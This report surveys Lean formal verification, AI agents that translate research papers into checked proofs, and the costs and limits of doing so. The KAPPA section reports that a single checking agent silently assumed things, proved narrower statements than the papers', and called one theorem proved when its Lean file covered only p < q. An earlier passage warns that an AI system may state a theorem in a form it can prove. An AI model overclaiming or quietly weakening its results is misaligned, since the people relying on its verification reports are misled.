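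Some Lean proofs require trust in much more than the kernel. Proofs that involve huge calculations can run them as compiled programs, which *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports is between a hundred and a thousand times faster than running them in the kernel. But the kernel does not check the results, so an error in the compiler or a mismatched program could cause Lean to accept a false theorem. The project therefore produced a second proof in which the kernel checks every calculation.

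*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project on verified software and hardware in which no person reviews any proof. Lean's kernel checks the mathematics, but it cannot check every step from the specification to the chip. No general tool translates Verilog, a standard language for circuit designs, into Lean, so other programs compare the designs at those steps. The project's three checkers disagreed twice, and the agents that had built them had to find out why. Such disagreements are useful because they reveal problems that a project with only one checker would miss.

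### Did the proof prove the right statement?

A perfect checker can still confirm the wrong theorem. Take Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. One way to state it formally is:

> For every number n there is a number p such that p is greater than n and p is prime.

Now change a few words:

> For every number n there is a number p such that if p is greater than n, then p is prime.

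The new version is trivial because p can be 0, which is never greater than n, so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a one-line proof, even if the theorem were named "infinitely many primes". Nie and colleagues' system made a similar mistake when it put a theorem's conclusions among its assumptions.

Someone who checks a formal statement also has to look up the definitions it uses. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in only a few lines: if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there and the statement excludes that point. The reader also has to confirm that Mathlib's zeta function is the usual one.

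Besides reading, Sutherland checked whether the formal proof could be used to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A badly written definition would probably have made some of those derivations fail. A new theorem with new definitions may have no known equivalents to try.

The risk is greater when one AI system writes both the statement and the proof. The system may settle on a version of the statement that it can prove, and nobody else will have written one to compare it with. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because it is short and famous, and was defined in a public library before anyone proved it.

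### What it costs to check a paper

She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, tested whether AI agents could translate ordinary research papers into Lean without changing what they claim. Their software, which uses Claude models, handles each numbered result in a statistics paper in turn:

1. One agent writes a formal statement and turns each step of the paper's proof into a separate claim.
2. Another agent compares these with the paper. If they match, the software records a digital fingerprint of the statement, which would reveal any later change.
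3. A prover tries to establish each step by the paper's own route. If the paper's reason does not work, the prover leaves the step open and goes on to the next.
4. An auditor recompiles the proof and checks its fingerprint and assumptions. If a step looks wrong, another agent investigates it, with a counterexample in Lean where possible, and a second agent has to confirm the problem.

The third step means that the software can find errors like the one in the "Ten advances" lemma.

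She and Wang tried this on three published papers that had later been corrected by their authors. The agents saw only the earlier versions and found the known error in each. One paper dropped a term that could not be positive and then stated the inequality the wrong way round, like arguing from a = b − 2 to a ≥ b, though its theorem was still true. Another claimed that a measure of evidence would average at most 1, whatever rule an observer used to decide when to stop. The agents found a counterexample, based on one toss of a fair coin, where the average is 5/4.

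Two of the corrections may have been in the models' training data. The third appeared in September 2026, after the training data ended, but She and Wang knew of it when they chose which parts of that paper to check. The software also found nine problems that were not in any correction, and She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand. Most were missing conditions in extreme cases, but two were theorems that are false as printed.

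| Subject of the paper | Results checked | First check | Check of the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing forecasts | 5 | $36.36, 130 minutes | $24.08, 83 minutes |
| Heavy-tailed distributions | 12 | $65.24, 171 minutes | $15.24, 54 minutes |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method | 6 | $36.37, 154 minutes | $31.28, 88 minutes |

This works out at five to seven dollars per result for a first check. Even at $65 a paper, checking all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts would cost only about $47,000, so money is probably not the main reason most of the results had no formal proof. But the manuscripts may be much harder to translate, since She and Wang deliberately chose papers whose mathematics Mathlib mostly covers.

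She and Wang also tried a cheaper method, giving the paper and Lean to a single AI agent that used one of the same models and asking it to check everything. The agent also found the three published errors, and it classified 20 of the 23 results correctly, compared with all 23 for the full system. But in six cases it assumed something without saying so, proved a narrower statement than the paper's, or gave no Lean evidence for part of its verdict. For example, it reported one theorem as proved when its Lean file covered p < q but not p > q. She and Wang had to read every file to find these restrictions.

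The full system also leaves work for people. In one test paper, a theorem involved a Brownian bridge, a kind of random path that the version of Mathlib in use did not define. The software described such a path by its properties and proved the theorem for every path that has them, assuming two cited results. If no such path existed, the theorem would be true but would apply to nothing, so a person has to confirm that one does. The first draft of every report the software wrote contained between 9 and 25 mistakes, which another agent found before delivery.

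She and Wang did not measure how long the remaining human checks take. They also consider 42 results in seven papers too few to estimate an error rate.

### Should anyone grade informal proofs?

If Lean can check proofs, it may seem pointless to train AI systems to grade informal ones. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, makes this case in four steps:

1. People use AI judges because nobody can check a long argument line by line, but a computer can do that once the argument is formal.
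2. The hard part is translating the theorem's statement faithfully. Writing a formal proof of that statement is the more tractable task.
3. Lean then does the checking, and unlike a panel of AI judges, it does not give an opinion that could be confidently wrong.
4. A judge is still needed to decide whether the formal statement is the one people meant.

Miranda directs this at QEDBench, the benchmark of expert-graded university proofs, and argues that researchers should test how well AI systems write formal statements.

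The Riemann proof strongly supports the argument. Few mathematicians would have trusted an AI grader's opinion of millions of lines, but the kernel's check and a short statement convinced mathematicians in a day. Cost is also becoming a weaker objection. QEDBench's experts spent about 46 minutes per proof, which would cost about $38 at $50 an hour, several times what She and Wang paid per result. The two papers covered different mathematics, so the comparison is rough.

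The second step is less certain. OpenAI released most of its October results without Lean proofs, although it had strong reason to supply them. Stating a theorem can also require definitions that no library contains, and someone must then judge those definitions too.

Sometimes people need to know whether a particular argument is correct, even when its conclusion is true. A teacher already knows that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, and a Lean proof of that fact would not show whether a student had proved it. Referees and authors have the same need when a theorem is true but its printed proof may be wrong. Software like KAPPA can help them because it follows the paper's reasoning, but it has to judge whether each formal step matches the printed one, which still means assessing an informal proof, in smaller pieces.

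Miranda explicitly limits the argument to proofs that someone can formalise. Many long arguments have no formal statement. Lean can confirm that a statistical test rarely gives a false alarm under certain assumptions, but it cannot check whether those assumptions hold in a particular drug trial. The physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied also depended on judgements about how a real object would behave. A person or a model still has to read arguments like these and look for wrong steps.
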